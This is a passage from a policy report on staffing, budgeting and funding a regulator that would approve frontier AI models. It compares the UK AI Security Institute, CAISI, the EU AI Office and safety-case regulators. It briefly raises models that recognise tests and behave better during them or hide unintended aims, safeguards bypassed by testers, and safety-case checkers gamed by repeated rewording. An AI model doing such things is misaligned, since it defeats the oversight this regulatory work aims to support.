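Real regulators are more complicated than the model, since they can share work between specialists and put urgent cases first. But the model shows why a regulator that keeps its experts fully busy will have long delays, and why removing a few unnecessary cases can help as much as hiring. Better submissions help similarly by reducing the time each case takes.

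Reducing the number of submissions is the best remedy when specialists spend much of their time on low-risk work. At BSR, for example, internal refurbishment made up 54% of gateway 2 decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. BSR's chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, told the Lords that a dangerous building could face a significant delay in getting approval for a shared fire alarm. However, Roe warned against exempting too much, because some of the worst failures at Grenfell came from badly done work on an existing building.

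## How many staff a regulator approving frontier AI would need

A regulator that decided whether to approve about 20 frontier AI models a year and repeated some of the companies' own tests would probably need between 130 and 180 staff. This estimate is rough, and other reasonable assumptions give answers from a few dozen people to more than a thousand. Most of the difference depends on whether the regulator mainly judges evidence gathered by others or runs the tests itself.

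### What the existing AI bodies do

Britain, the US and the EU each have a public body that tests or supervises frontier AI, but developers do not need approval from any of these bodies to release a model.

| Body | Approximate staff | Can it demand access to models? | Must it approve releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 100 | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 33 (estimated from its budget) | No | No |
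| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | Yes | No |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI describes itself on its website as a government directorate that supports research. It has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. A regulator approving frontier AI would need that information, because a safety case must address problems that arise in training.

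Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI waited 17 days to regain access. A regulator with the power to approve models would be in a stronger position, since a company that refused it access would not get approval.

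The British government may give itself more power. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers not to release any system whose risks they could not adequately control, but for now this is only a request.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models and develops standards. The American think tank IFP estimates that CAISI has about $15 million in funding for the 2026 fiscal year and would need $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. After IFP's allowances for overheads, contractors and computing, $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $84 million for about 185.

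A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026: *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026: *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Even so, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That could be right if companies are afraid to release a model over the government's objections.

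An informal system like this makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had become an informal second boss for the centre's staff. By then the centre had apparently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

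The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest of the three to a regulator. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and, since August 2026, fine them. But developers do not need its approval to release a model.

Testing a model is easier than approving one. A tester can choose which questions to study, skip a model in a busy month and publish whatever it finds. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. A regulator with the power to approve the model would have had to decide whether Anthropic's whole argument for releasing it was good enough, including the parts nobody outside the company had tested. It would also have to be ready to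 defend a refusal in court.

### How many models would need approval

Six developers released at least ten major models in 2026. OpenAI released at least three (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), as did Anthropic (Claude Mythos, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2). Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba released at least one each.

Ten submissions a year is a minimum. Planning for 20 allows for other developers, further releases, and updates large enough to need a new assessment.

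The law would have to define what counts as a submission, and the definition could easily double or halve how many there are. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a regulator could treat them as one safety case or two. It would also have more cases to review if companies needed approval to use a model internally before release.

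Some developers might not submit anything to the regulator. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) can let people run it anywhere without opening an office in the regulator's country. The regulator would have less to assess but might have to spend time on enforcement instead.

### An estimate from nine industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, made an early estimate of how many staff public bodies would need to audit advanced AI, using "audit" to include testing, inspection and monitoring. They estimated how many public employees did this work in nine auditing regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU, and divided each number by the industry's revenue. For seven of the regimes, they scaled the result to the US generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion.

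| What the public body oversees | Audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff if scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Civil aircraft | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 11 | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 50 | 3.6 | – |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 19 | 2.3 | – |
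| Radio devices | 8 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | About 0 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when an accident could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, companies' claims are costly to check and the information is sensitive. Public bodies also tend to do more when a few companies dominate the industry. If frontier AI is like nuclear power or aviation in these respects, its public auditor should have a similar number of staff relative to the industry's size. Stein and colleagues therefore conclude that a country like the US may need hundreds of people to audit AI.

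The direction of this argument seems right, but the numbers are weak. The ratios range from about zero to 67, so the answer depends almost entirely on which industry AI resembles. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is rough and that revenue may not reflect the demand for audits. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the aircraft ratio would give about 2,900 staff, even if companies released no more models than before.

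The highest ratio, for nuclear cybersecurity, is also the least reliable. It divides 36 staff by an estimate of what US nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity products. Dividing by the nuclear industry's revenue would have given a much lower ratio. The spending estimate is $0.36 billion, which gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not the published 67.

They also had to guess how many people did the relevant work. For aircraft, for example, they took a division of 5,140 people with three areas of responsibility and assumed that a third worked in each.

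Finally, the method assumes that existing regulators have about the right number of staff. The aircraft figure comes from the FAA, so using its ratio could reproduce the shortage of experts behind its weak oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### An estimate from eleven experts

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 people how much work it takes to audit one model. Three worked for AI developers, three for regulators' AI audit teams, three for nonprofit auditors and two for universities. The figures below are for one to three years after early 2024, assuming AI turns out to be a high-risk industry.

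| Part of the model evaluation | Person-months per model |
|---|---|
| Experts trying to get dangerous help from the model | 10–100 |
| Tests of dangerous abilities and behaviour, using extra software or access to the model's internals | 10–100 |
| Studies of how people use the model and how it affects them | 10–100 |
| Studies of effects on wider society | 10–100 |
| Technical documents and standard benchmarks | 1.75–4 |
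| Judging the results and making recommendations | 3–20 |
| Managing the project | 2–5 |
| Total | 47–429 |

The first four rows make up at least 85% of the total, so whether a regulator needs dozens or hundreds of evaluators depends mainly on whether each of these tests takes 10 people or 100.

Judging the evidence takes much less work than gathering it. The table's 3 to 20 person-months cover only the model evaluation. Judging the company's governance, data and cybersecurity as well brings the total to about 4.5 to 24 person-months.

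AISI's experience suggests that the upper figure is too high for the testing that governments do now. If evaluating one model took 429 person-months, AISI's 100 employees could evaluate fewer than three models a year, working on nothing else. At 47 person-months, they could evaluate about 25. AISI has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its team bypassed the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. But AISI may not run all the tests in the table on every model, so its experience is only weak evidence for the lower figure.

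The experts also gave their estimates before AI agents could do much of the engineering. Agents should make many tests faster to set up and run. But they also create more to test, because an agent that works for hours can go wrong in more ways than a chatbot that answers one question. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### From person-months to staff

Multiplying the person-months per model by the number of submissions a year and dividing by 12 gives the full-time equivalent staff needed. This is a simpler version of the workload formula used for offshore safety cases. At 20 submissions a year, judging the evidence would take about 8 to 40 people, while running and judging every model evaluation would take about 78 to 715. Neither range includes overhead, research or inspection.

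| What the regulator does | 10 submissions a year | 20 submissions a year | 40 submissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the evidence once | 4–20 | 8–40 | 15–80 |
| Judges the evidence, and starts again for half the submissions | 6–30 | 11–60 | 23–120 |
| Judges the evidence and repeats one of the four large tests | 12–103 | 24–207 | 48–413 |
| Runs and judges every model evaluation | 39–358 | 78–715 | 156–1,430 |

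As with offshore safety cases, the number of staff needed depends more on how deeply the regulator checks than on whether it adds a round of review. Repeating one large test per model would at least triple the staff needed to judge the evidence, while judging half the submissions a second time would increase that staff by 50%.

The experts gave an 80% interval for each task, and these ranges add up the low ends and the high ends, so they are not confidence intervals for the totals. The total would reach the low end only if every task were quick, and the high end only if every task were slow. If the tasks vary independently, the true total is very likely to lie well inside the range, but it could fall outside if the experts misjudged every task in the same direction.

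The annual figures also don't show peaks in workload. If judging a case takes 24 person-months, a regulator with a 30-day deadline needs 24 people working on that case at once. With a three-month deadline, like HSE's for a new drilling rig, it needs eight.

If 20 submissions a year arrived at random times, four or more would arrive in the same month about once a year. Reviewing four cases of this size in a month would take 96 people, compared with an average of 40 over the year. Competing developers may also release models close together, which would make the peaks higher. A regulator that had to decide within 30 days would therefore need many more staff than the table shows, or permission to make companies wait.

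### How this compares with HSE and ONR

The estimates for AI are not absurd by the standards of other safety case regulators. Assuming 1,630 working hours a year, as earlier for HSE and ONR, judging the evidence for one AI model would take about 600 to 3,300 hours, or 2 to 11 times as long as the 300-hour offshore case. The full model evaluation would take about 6,400 to 58,000 hours, less than the 81,000 hours in the earlier illustration of a new reactor design.

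ONR took about five years to assess the UK HPR1000 reactor, whereas Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and released Claude Mythos 5.2 that November. A regulator that took five years to assess a model would finish long after the developer had replaced it.

Frequent releases might reduce the work per case if each safety case built on the last one. If half of the 20 submissions were revisions needing a third of the usual work, judging them all would take 27 people instead of 40 at the upper estimate. But the regulator would need to check that the old evidence still applied. A new model might, for example, recognise a test that its predecessor had not, and behave better than usual during it. AISI is studying whether models do this.

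Having few developers also helps, because the regulator could assign one lead assessor to each company, who would get to know its methods and staff. HSE's offshore specialists cannot do this as easily because they oversee hundreds of installations.

The field's immaturity, by contrast, means that a new AI regulator should expect to need more research staff, and more hours per case, than a mature regulator with equally complicated cases. An offshore assessor can compare a fire wall with decades of good practice. But AISI said that current AI safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An AI assessor would therefore often have to decide whether a test is valid before deciding whether the model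 passed it.

### The specialists a regulator would need

HSE can advertise for a chartered process engineer, but AI safety has no equivalent qualification and no agreed list of disciplines. The list below draws on the skills Stein and colleagues mention, AISI's areas of work, and the main claims an AI safety case is likely to contain.

| Discipline | What the specialist would judge |
|---|---|
| Evaluation design and statistics | Whether the tests measure what the company says they do |
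| Cyberattacks | Whether the model could attack computer systems or help someone else do so |
| Biological weapons | Whether the model gives useful help that an amateur could not easily find elsewhere |
| Chemical and nuclear weapons | The same question for these weapons |
| Safeguards against misuse | How easily a user could get round the model's refusals and filters |
| Alignment and deception | Whether the model might pursue aims its developer did not intend, or hide them during tests |
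| Interpretability | Whether evidence from inside the model supports the company's claims |
| Control of AI agents | Whether the company could detect and stop a harmful action in time |
| Training and data | Whether the training process could have caused problems that the tests missed |
| Information security | Whether a thief or an employee could steal the model |
| Human behaviour and society | Whether the model manipulates people or harms them in other ways |
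| Management and emergency response | Whether the company's staff would notice a problem and act on it |

To have two specialists in each discipline, the regulator would need 24 people. Eight, the low end of the range for judging evidence, would be too few even if the work added up to only eight full-time jobs.

Some people could cover two related disciplines, such as alignment and interpretability. But an expert on interpretability probably couldn't judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would produce a dangerous virus. The regulator could borrow weapons experts from defence and intelligence agencies, if those agencies could spare them at short notice.

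### A possible staffing plan

The following plan is for a regulator that receives 20 submissions a year from six developers. The regulator judges all the evidence and repeats one large test for each model.

| Work | Full-time staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the evidence | 24 | Middle of the 8–40 range, and two people per discipline |
| Repeating one large test per model | 50 | 30 person-months for each of 20 models |
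| Leading the assessments | 6 | One person per developer |
| Inspecting the developers | 12 | Two people per developer |
| Research, guidance and training | 20 | An assumption |
| Total | 112 | |

The regulator would also need support staff. IFP assumes one for every six to ten technical staff, based on organisations such as AISI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One for every six would add 19 people, for a total of 131. ONR has about 0.6 support staff for each member of its regulatory staff. That ratio would add 67 people, for a total of 179.

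The higher figure is probably safer for an independent regulator, which would need its own corporate functions, as ONR does. AISI is part of a government department and can presumably use some of the department's services.

Repeating the large test is the most uncertain part of the plan. If it took 100 person-months per model instead of 30, the regulator would need another 117 specialists. If the regulator repeated no tests, it would need 50 fewer specialists but would have to rely on the companies and their contractors for nearly all its evidence. A sensible compromise might be to repeat a test only when a claim was both doubtful and important to the decision.

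This plan also assumes that everyone is fully trained, which would not be true in the first two years. The regulator could reduce the early workload by starting with the few most capable models.

### Licensed private evaluators

A regulator could license private firms to evaluate models and judge the firms' reports itself. Stein and colleagues suggest that private firms, under public oversight, audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. They want public bodies directly involved in the most critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals.

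This division of work seems sensible, but it might not save many staff. Gathering the evidence on governance, data and security takes about 5 to 21 person-months per model, compared with 40 to 400 for the four large tests. The saving would be much larger if private firms could do some of those tests too. Studies of how a model affects its users are good candidates, because they often do not require access to the model's internals.

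Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for evaluating AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. A regulator could use the same system for evaluations of frontier models, though a firm certified as generally competent could still get a particular report wrong.

The regulator would still have to be an intelligent customer. Suppose it paid private firms to do all the repeated testing in the staffing plan, which is 50 people's work. If every five days of the firms' work needed one day of supervision, as assumed earlier for ONR's contracts, the regulator would need ten specialists to supervise it. It would need 40 fewer staff but would have to pay the firms.

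Who chooses the evaluator also matters. Stein and colleagues point out that an auditor chosen by the company may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The regulator could avoid this by choosing an evaluator from a licensed pool and billing the company. But the pool might be small, and some firms in it may already work for the developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outside evaluators much closer access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential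 information and ask for delays.

An evaluator inside the company does not have to relearn how its systems work for each release, and can see problems that arise during training but never appear in the safety case. This could save the regulator a lot of time just before a release, when it is busiest.

However, these evaluators work by agreement with the company and within limits it has accepted. A regulator could use their reports as evidence but would be unwise to treat them as a substitute for its own inspection. METR also works inside both companies, so an error in its methods could affect the evidence on both companies' models.

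A regulator with legal powers could place its own inspectors in the companies instead. The staffing plan's 12 inspectors would allow two at each developer. The regulator should move them regularly between developers, since people who work beside a company's engineers for years may start to see problems the way the engineers do. Someone who has not worked inside the company should make the final decision on its safety case.

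### AI tools that check safety cases

AI tools could reduce work for both developers and regulators. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to run evaluations, write up the results, and watch for and report incidents. They also expect regulators' AI systems to answer companies' questions almost instantly. They think some tasks should stay with humans, and note that some kinds of testing involve human testers by definition.

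An AI tool could find contradictions in a safety case, check that every claim has evidence, and rerun the company's analysis. It could also read all the records of a test, while a human assessor might have time for only a small sample. A regulator could start using such a tool for these tasks now, as long as a specialist checked the problems it found.

The main objection to using AI to check safety cases is that the checker may share the faults of the model it checks. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the flaws will get past both, but if they learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, up to 10% could. The risk is particularly high if a developer's model writes the safety case and a closely related model checks it.

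A company could also learn, even unintentionally, to write safety cases in wording that the checker passes. If it can test drafts on a similar tool, it can keep changing the wording until the tool flags no problems. O'Keefe and Frazier say that AI systems for checking compliance should ideally resist manipulation, and that a company that misleads such a system should lose any legal protection it gets from using it.

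Using checkers from several developers would make shared faults less likely, but the regulator could not simply send one company's secrets to another company's model, so it would need to run the checkers on computers it controlled. Open-weight models make this possible, although they are less capable than the best closed ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith alone. That includes the outputs of an AI that checks safety cases. To test the checker, the regulator could insert known flaws into old safety cases and count how many it finds. Some of the flaws should be subtle, such as a test the model could have recognised as a test, because the checker will probably find missing pages and wrong totals easily.

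If a reliable tool halved the time needed to judge evidence, the regulator would need 12 fewer full-time posts. It could not cut all 12 without leaving some disciplines with only one specialist, so it would do better to use the time saved for deeper checks. Halving the work of repeating tests would remove the need for 25 posts, and these would be easier to cut.

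## How to pay for a frontier AI regulator and attract its staff

The regulator in the staffing plan, with 179 staff and 20 submissions a year, would probably cost about £40 million a year. AI developers could pay most of that once the regulator is running. They can't easily pay for the first year, when the regulator has staff to train but no safety cases to charge for.

### From staff to money

ONR had operating costs of £105.6 million in 2025/26 and 658 full-time equivalent staff, or about £160,000 per full-time equivalent. About £116,000 of this went on pay and pensions, and the other £44,000 went on other costs such as offices, IT and outside contracts.

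At £160,000 each, 40 people judging evidence would cost £6.4 million a year and 715 people running every model evaluation would cost £114 million, excluding support staff. The 179-person plan, which includes support staff, would cost £28.6 million a year.

ONR's average leaves out three costs that an AI regulator would face:

- **Higher salaries.** AISI's adverts in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000. If a typical ONR inspector earns about £100,000, an extra £40,000 would bring the regulator's specialists close to the top of that range. With employer's national insurance but no extra pension, this costs £46,000 a head, or £5.2 million for the plan's 112 specialists.
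- **Computing for tests.** An invented £150,000 per model gives £3 million. This is close to the 8% of staff and overhead costs that IFP allows for CAISI.
- **Secure facilities.** Another invented £3 million a year pays for rooms and networks safe enough to hold developers' secrets.

The total is £39.8 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the plan | Annual cost |
|---|---|
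| None | £39.8 million |
| Repeating a large test takes 100 person-months, not 30 | £82.1 million |
| Computing costs £1 million per model, not £150,000 | £56.8 million |
| Specialists earn £80,000 more than at ONR, not £40,000 | £44.9 million |
| Secure facilities cost twice as much | £42.8 million |
| The regulator repeats no tests | £21.7 million |

The size of the repeated tests affects the budget most by far, because longer tests need more specialists, support staff and computing. Doubling the salary premium adds only 13% to the budget, so underpaying specialists would be a poor way to save money.

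The plan works out at about £2 million per submission. For comparison, ONR spent £18.1 million on generic design assessment in 2025/26, about £6 million for each of the three small reactor designs it was working on.

### How this compares with existing budgets

The budgets of AISI and CAISI are the closest available comparison. The table converts dollars at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

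| Body or proposal | Annual budget | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, regular funding | $10 million | £7 million |
| CAISI, including a temporary loan | $15 million | £11 million |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | £19 million |
| US government's request for CAISI, 2027 fiscal year | $27 million | £20 million |
| The 179-person regulator | – | £40 million |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | £63 million |
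| AISI | – | £66 million |

The EU AI Office's staff of more than 125 would cost at least £20 million at ONR's average, before any computing.

IFP built its $84 million estimate from the tasks the US government has given CAISI. The last four rows below follow from IFP's percentages, and the figure for leadership and support is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Part of IFP's estimate | Cost |
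|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7 million |
| Other overheads | about $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1 million |
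| Computing | about $5.7 million |

This would pay for about 185 people, almost the same number as in the staffing plan, but costs over 50% more. Most of the difference arises because IFP assumes that every employee costs about $350,000 (£261,000). IFP acknowledges that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. With IFP's costs, the 179-person regulator would need about £61 million. A range of £40–60 million therefore seems reasonable for the plan, provided the tests are not much larger than expected.

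IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to this work as Britain does. That comparison is not much help in setting a budget, because assessing six developers takes about the same work whatever the size of the country.

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or up to £660,000 per technical employee, four times ONR's average. But part of that funds outside research, which a regulator could leave to others. AISI also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Without such access, a new regulator might need far more than £150,000 of computing per model.

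HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI but did not say over how many years. If the money is spread evenly over three years, it would raise AISI's budget to £106 million a year.

Developers could also give the regulator free computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory. A regulator should be wary of such gifts from companies it assesses, because a company could withdraw them after an unwelcome decision. A law requiring each developer to provide whatever access is needed for testing would be safer.

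### How far public pay falls short

Public bodies pay well by government standards but much less than the developers do.

| Post | Advertised or assumed salary |
|---|---|
| AISI technical staff, 2025 | about £65,000–145,000 |
| CAISI technical staff, IFP's assumption | $195,200 (£145,000) |
| Director at AISI | £100,000–162,500 |
| AI innovation director, Cabinet Office, 2026 | up to £163,000 |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI, December 2025 | $555,000 (£414,000), plus shares |

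The two British director posts, one in an AISI advert and the other in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Dunton, 2026), have almost the same maximum salary. This suggests that a civil service pay band, rather than the market for AI experts, sets the limit.

OpenAI's salary is more than two and a half times that maximum, excluding the shares. One senior job at one company is a small sample, and most of the regulator's specialists would be more junior. Still, an extra £40,000 would not close the gap. It would mainly help recruit people who want to work for the regulator but can't afford too large a pay cut.

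IFP thinks CAISI needs to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and points out that CAISI's parent agency already has special powers to do so.

### What has worked in hiring

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying lower salaries than the private sector.

Part of the explanation may be that AISI tried to change how government recruits. The people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields, and a slow process does particular harm when a good candidate may have another offer within weeks. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, about its recruitment problem in 2024. The Commission allows ten kinds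 of exception to its normal recruitment rules, including for urgent short-term needs and specialist expertise.

Access to unreleased models probably also attracts staff, because few researchers outside the developers can study them. But AISI cannot compel developers to give it access. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. A regulator with a legal right of access could more firmly promise candidates that they would be able to study unreleased models.

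AISI's success in hiring may not carry over to a regulator. AISI offers research, whereas an assessor spends much of the week reading a company's safety case and may have to defend a refusal in court. Some people who joined AISI would not want that job. A regulator could make it more appealing by sharing out the research. The staffing plan has 20 people for research, guidance and training, and if all 112 specialists shared that work, each could spend nearly a day a week on it.

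Fixed terms can help too, since an engineer may accept lower pay for a few years but not for a whole career. But if half the specialists were on two-year terms, 28 would leave each year, a quarter of the total, and many would go just as they had learned the job. With four-year terms, 14 would leave each year, which is still about twice ONR's turnover rate but seems manageable.

Other public bodies can lend staff at first. IFP suggests that partner agencies temporarily assign staff to CAISI, but calls such measures piecemeal and says they would not be enough even for its limited version of CAISI.

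Good pay will not keep people in a badly run organisation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the next resigned after a few months. Other staff have left too, though it is not clear how many went to AI companies. By November CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

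### Leaving for industry and owning shares

Developers will want to hire a regulator's specialists, partly because the specialists know how the regulator judges a safety case. An assessor who hopes to join a developer soon may be reluctant to reject its model.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules restrict the outside jobs that civil servants can take when they leave. In November 2026, the Civil Service Commission published a review of the rules for senior officials and special advisers and recommended ways to modernise them. An AI regulator should apply its own rules to junior specialists too, because they write the findings that its decisions are based on.

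A waiting period is fairer if the regulator pays for it. Suppose 14 specialists leave each year, seven of them to join developers, and those seven each spend six months on full pay before starting the new job. At about £160,000 a year each in pay and employer contributions, this would cost under £0.6 million, or 1.4% of the budget.

Shares are a harder problem, because recruits from a developer may own shares in it worth many times their new salary. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that affect their financial interests, with exemptions for small holdings. ONR keeps a register of its board members' outside interests.

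An assessor who still owns shares in a former employer gains when the regulator delays a rival's model, so keeping them away from that employer's safety cases is not enough. With only six developers, the simplest rule is that nobody who works on safety cases may own shares or options in any of them, except through a broad investment fund. Recruits who cannot sell immediately could work on research and guidance until they can.

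### The main ways to pay

Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The possible sources have quite different weaknesses.

| Source | Independence | Steadiness | Money before the first case | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Ministers can use the budget to apply pressure | Depends on each year's budget | Yes | None |
| Hourly charges | Good if the law sets them | Falls when companies submit less | No | Heavy |
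| Levy on revenue | Good, but a few companies pay most of it | Good | Only with a loan or grant | Light |
| Fees for breaches | Companies may suspect the regulator's motives | Poor | No | Depends on compliance |

**General taxation** is the only funding source that works from the first day, but it can be unreliable. In June 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation does not itself provide the money. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that Congress had still not settled funding for the 2027 fiscal year, and that temporary funding would expire on 11 December.

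Reorganisations can also cause delays. After Britain's new government disbanded AISI's parent department, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a replacement would take 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. AISI's funding, at least, has not suffered, since the Treasury promised the extra £120 million soon afterwards.

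CAISI's troubles also show how political control can affect a tax-funded body. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House involvement could lead the centre to change or mute its findings. Others thought it might bring more money, and both could happen.

With **hourly charges**, each company pays for the time the regulator spends on it, as at HSE and ONR. If each of the 112 specialists recorded half of their 1,630 working hours against particular companies, the regulator would have to charge about £436 an hour to recover £39.8 million, compared with HSE's offshore rate of £332. The main problem is that a start-up with one model would pay about £2 million, the same as a large company with a similar model.

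In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyses a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. She warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up first tries to build a frontier model. She found that the effect depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, and that the proposal settled neither.

Khan also points out that under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Companies would therefore lose little if CAISI ran short of money, whereas a shortage at a regulator that had to approve each release would delay their products. Requiring approval would give developers a selfish reason to support proper funding, but also a reason to press for quicker and less thorough assessments.

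**Fees for breaches**, like HSE's fee for intervention, could only be a small supplement. Even if the plan's 12 inspectors billed every chargeable hour at £436, they would raise about £4.3 million, or 11% of the budget. It would be sensible to budget for no income from this source.

**A levy on revenue** is the best choice for most of the regular costs, because it brings in money even when developers submit few models. If the levy covered the whole £39.8 million, a company with 1% of the industry's revenue would pay £0.4 million a year. Even against the US generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion, the levy would be only about 0.2%.

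### Two levies on technology companies

The EU and Britain have both created levies to pay for regulating online platforms, and both offer useful lessons.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines pay the European Commission an annual fee for the cost of supervising them. The Commission divides the cost mainly by how many people in the EU use each service. No company's fee may exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

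The cap protects companies that make little money, but it also means that a company with no profit pays nothing, however many users it has, and the other companies have to make up the difference. This would be a serious flaw in an AI levy, because OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned for most of their history. A levy tied to profit could have exempted two of the developers that create the most work for a regulator.

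Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had put its method of counting users in those individual decisions instead of in a separate legal act with its own procedure. The court did not rule against the levy itself, and it temporarily kept the fees in force so that the Commission could correct the error. A new AI regulator should get its whole fee formula, including how to count revenue or users, into law before it sends its first invoice.

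Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, charge companies a fee based on their worldwide revenue from the online services it regulates. Companies pay only if this revenue is at least £250 million and at least £10 million of it comes from the UK. Small companies therefore pay nothing, but still have to obey the law.

Ofcom also had to hire people before it could collect fees. It paid for this preparation by keeping some of the money it receives from licensing radio spectrum, and the Act requires it to recover the costs later from the companies that pay fees. An AI regulator would have no spectrum to license, but a government loan repaid from later fees would serve the same purpose.

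An AI levy based on revenue would have its own problems. Google and Alibaba use their models inside many other products, so someone would have to decide how much of their revenue comes from AI. A developer could also build a dangerous model before it earns any revenue, and would pay no levy in the year it needed the most attention. Charging for each submission as well would partly solve this.

### A budget for the first three years

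In the following illustration, the regulator starts with 60 staff and reaches 179 in the third year. The illustration assumes no submissions in the first year, ten in the second and 20 in the third. The first year's cost includes £8 million to fit out secure facilities. Total spending on salaries and the pay premium rises with the number of staff.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
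| Staff | 60 | 120 | 179 |
| Total cost | £19.8 million | £27.2 million | £39.8 million |
| Government grant | £19.8 million | £10.2 million | £4.8 million |
| Levy on developers' revenue | – | £12.0 million | £25.0 million |
| Charges for submissions | – | £5.0 million | £10.0 million |

The charge averages £500,000 per submission, a quarter of the full cost of £2 million. This is enough to discourage a company from submitting a half-finished safety case, but much less of a barrier than charging the full cost. The regulator could charge by the hour up to a cap, and use part of the grant to reduce the bill for developers below a revenue threshold. The rest of the grant would pay for research that benefits the public.

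Over three years the government would contribute £34.8 million, or 40% of the total. It could treat the first year's £19.8 million as a loan, as Britain in effect did with Ofcom. Repaying the loan over five years, without interest, would add about £4 million a year to the levy. Developers that entered the market later would then help pay the regulator's start-up costs, which seems fair, since they would benefit from its experience.

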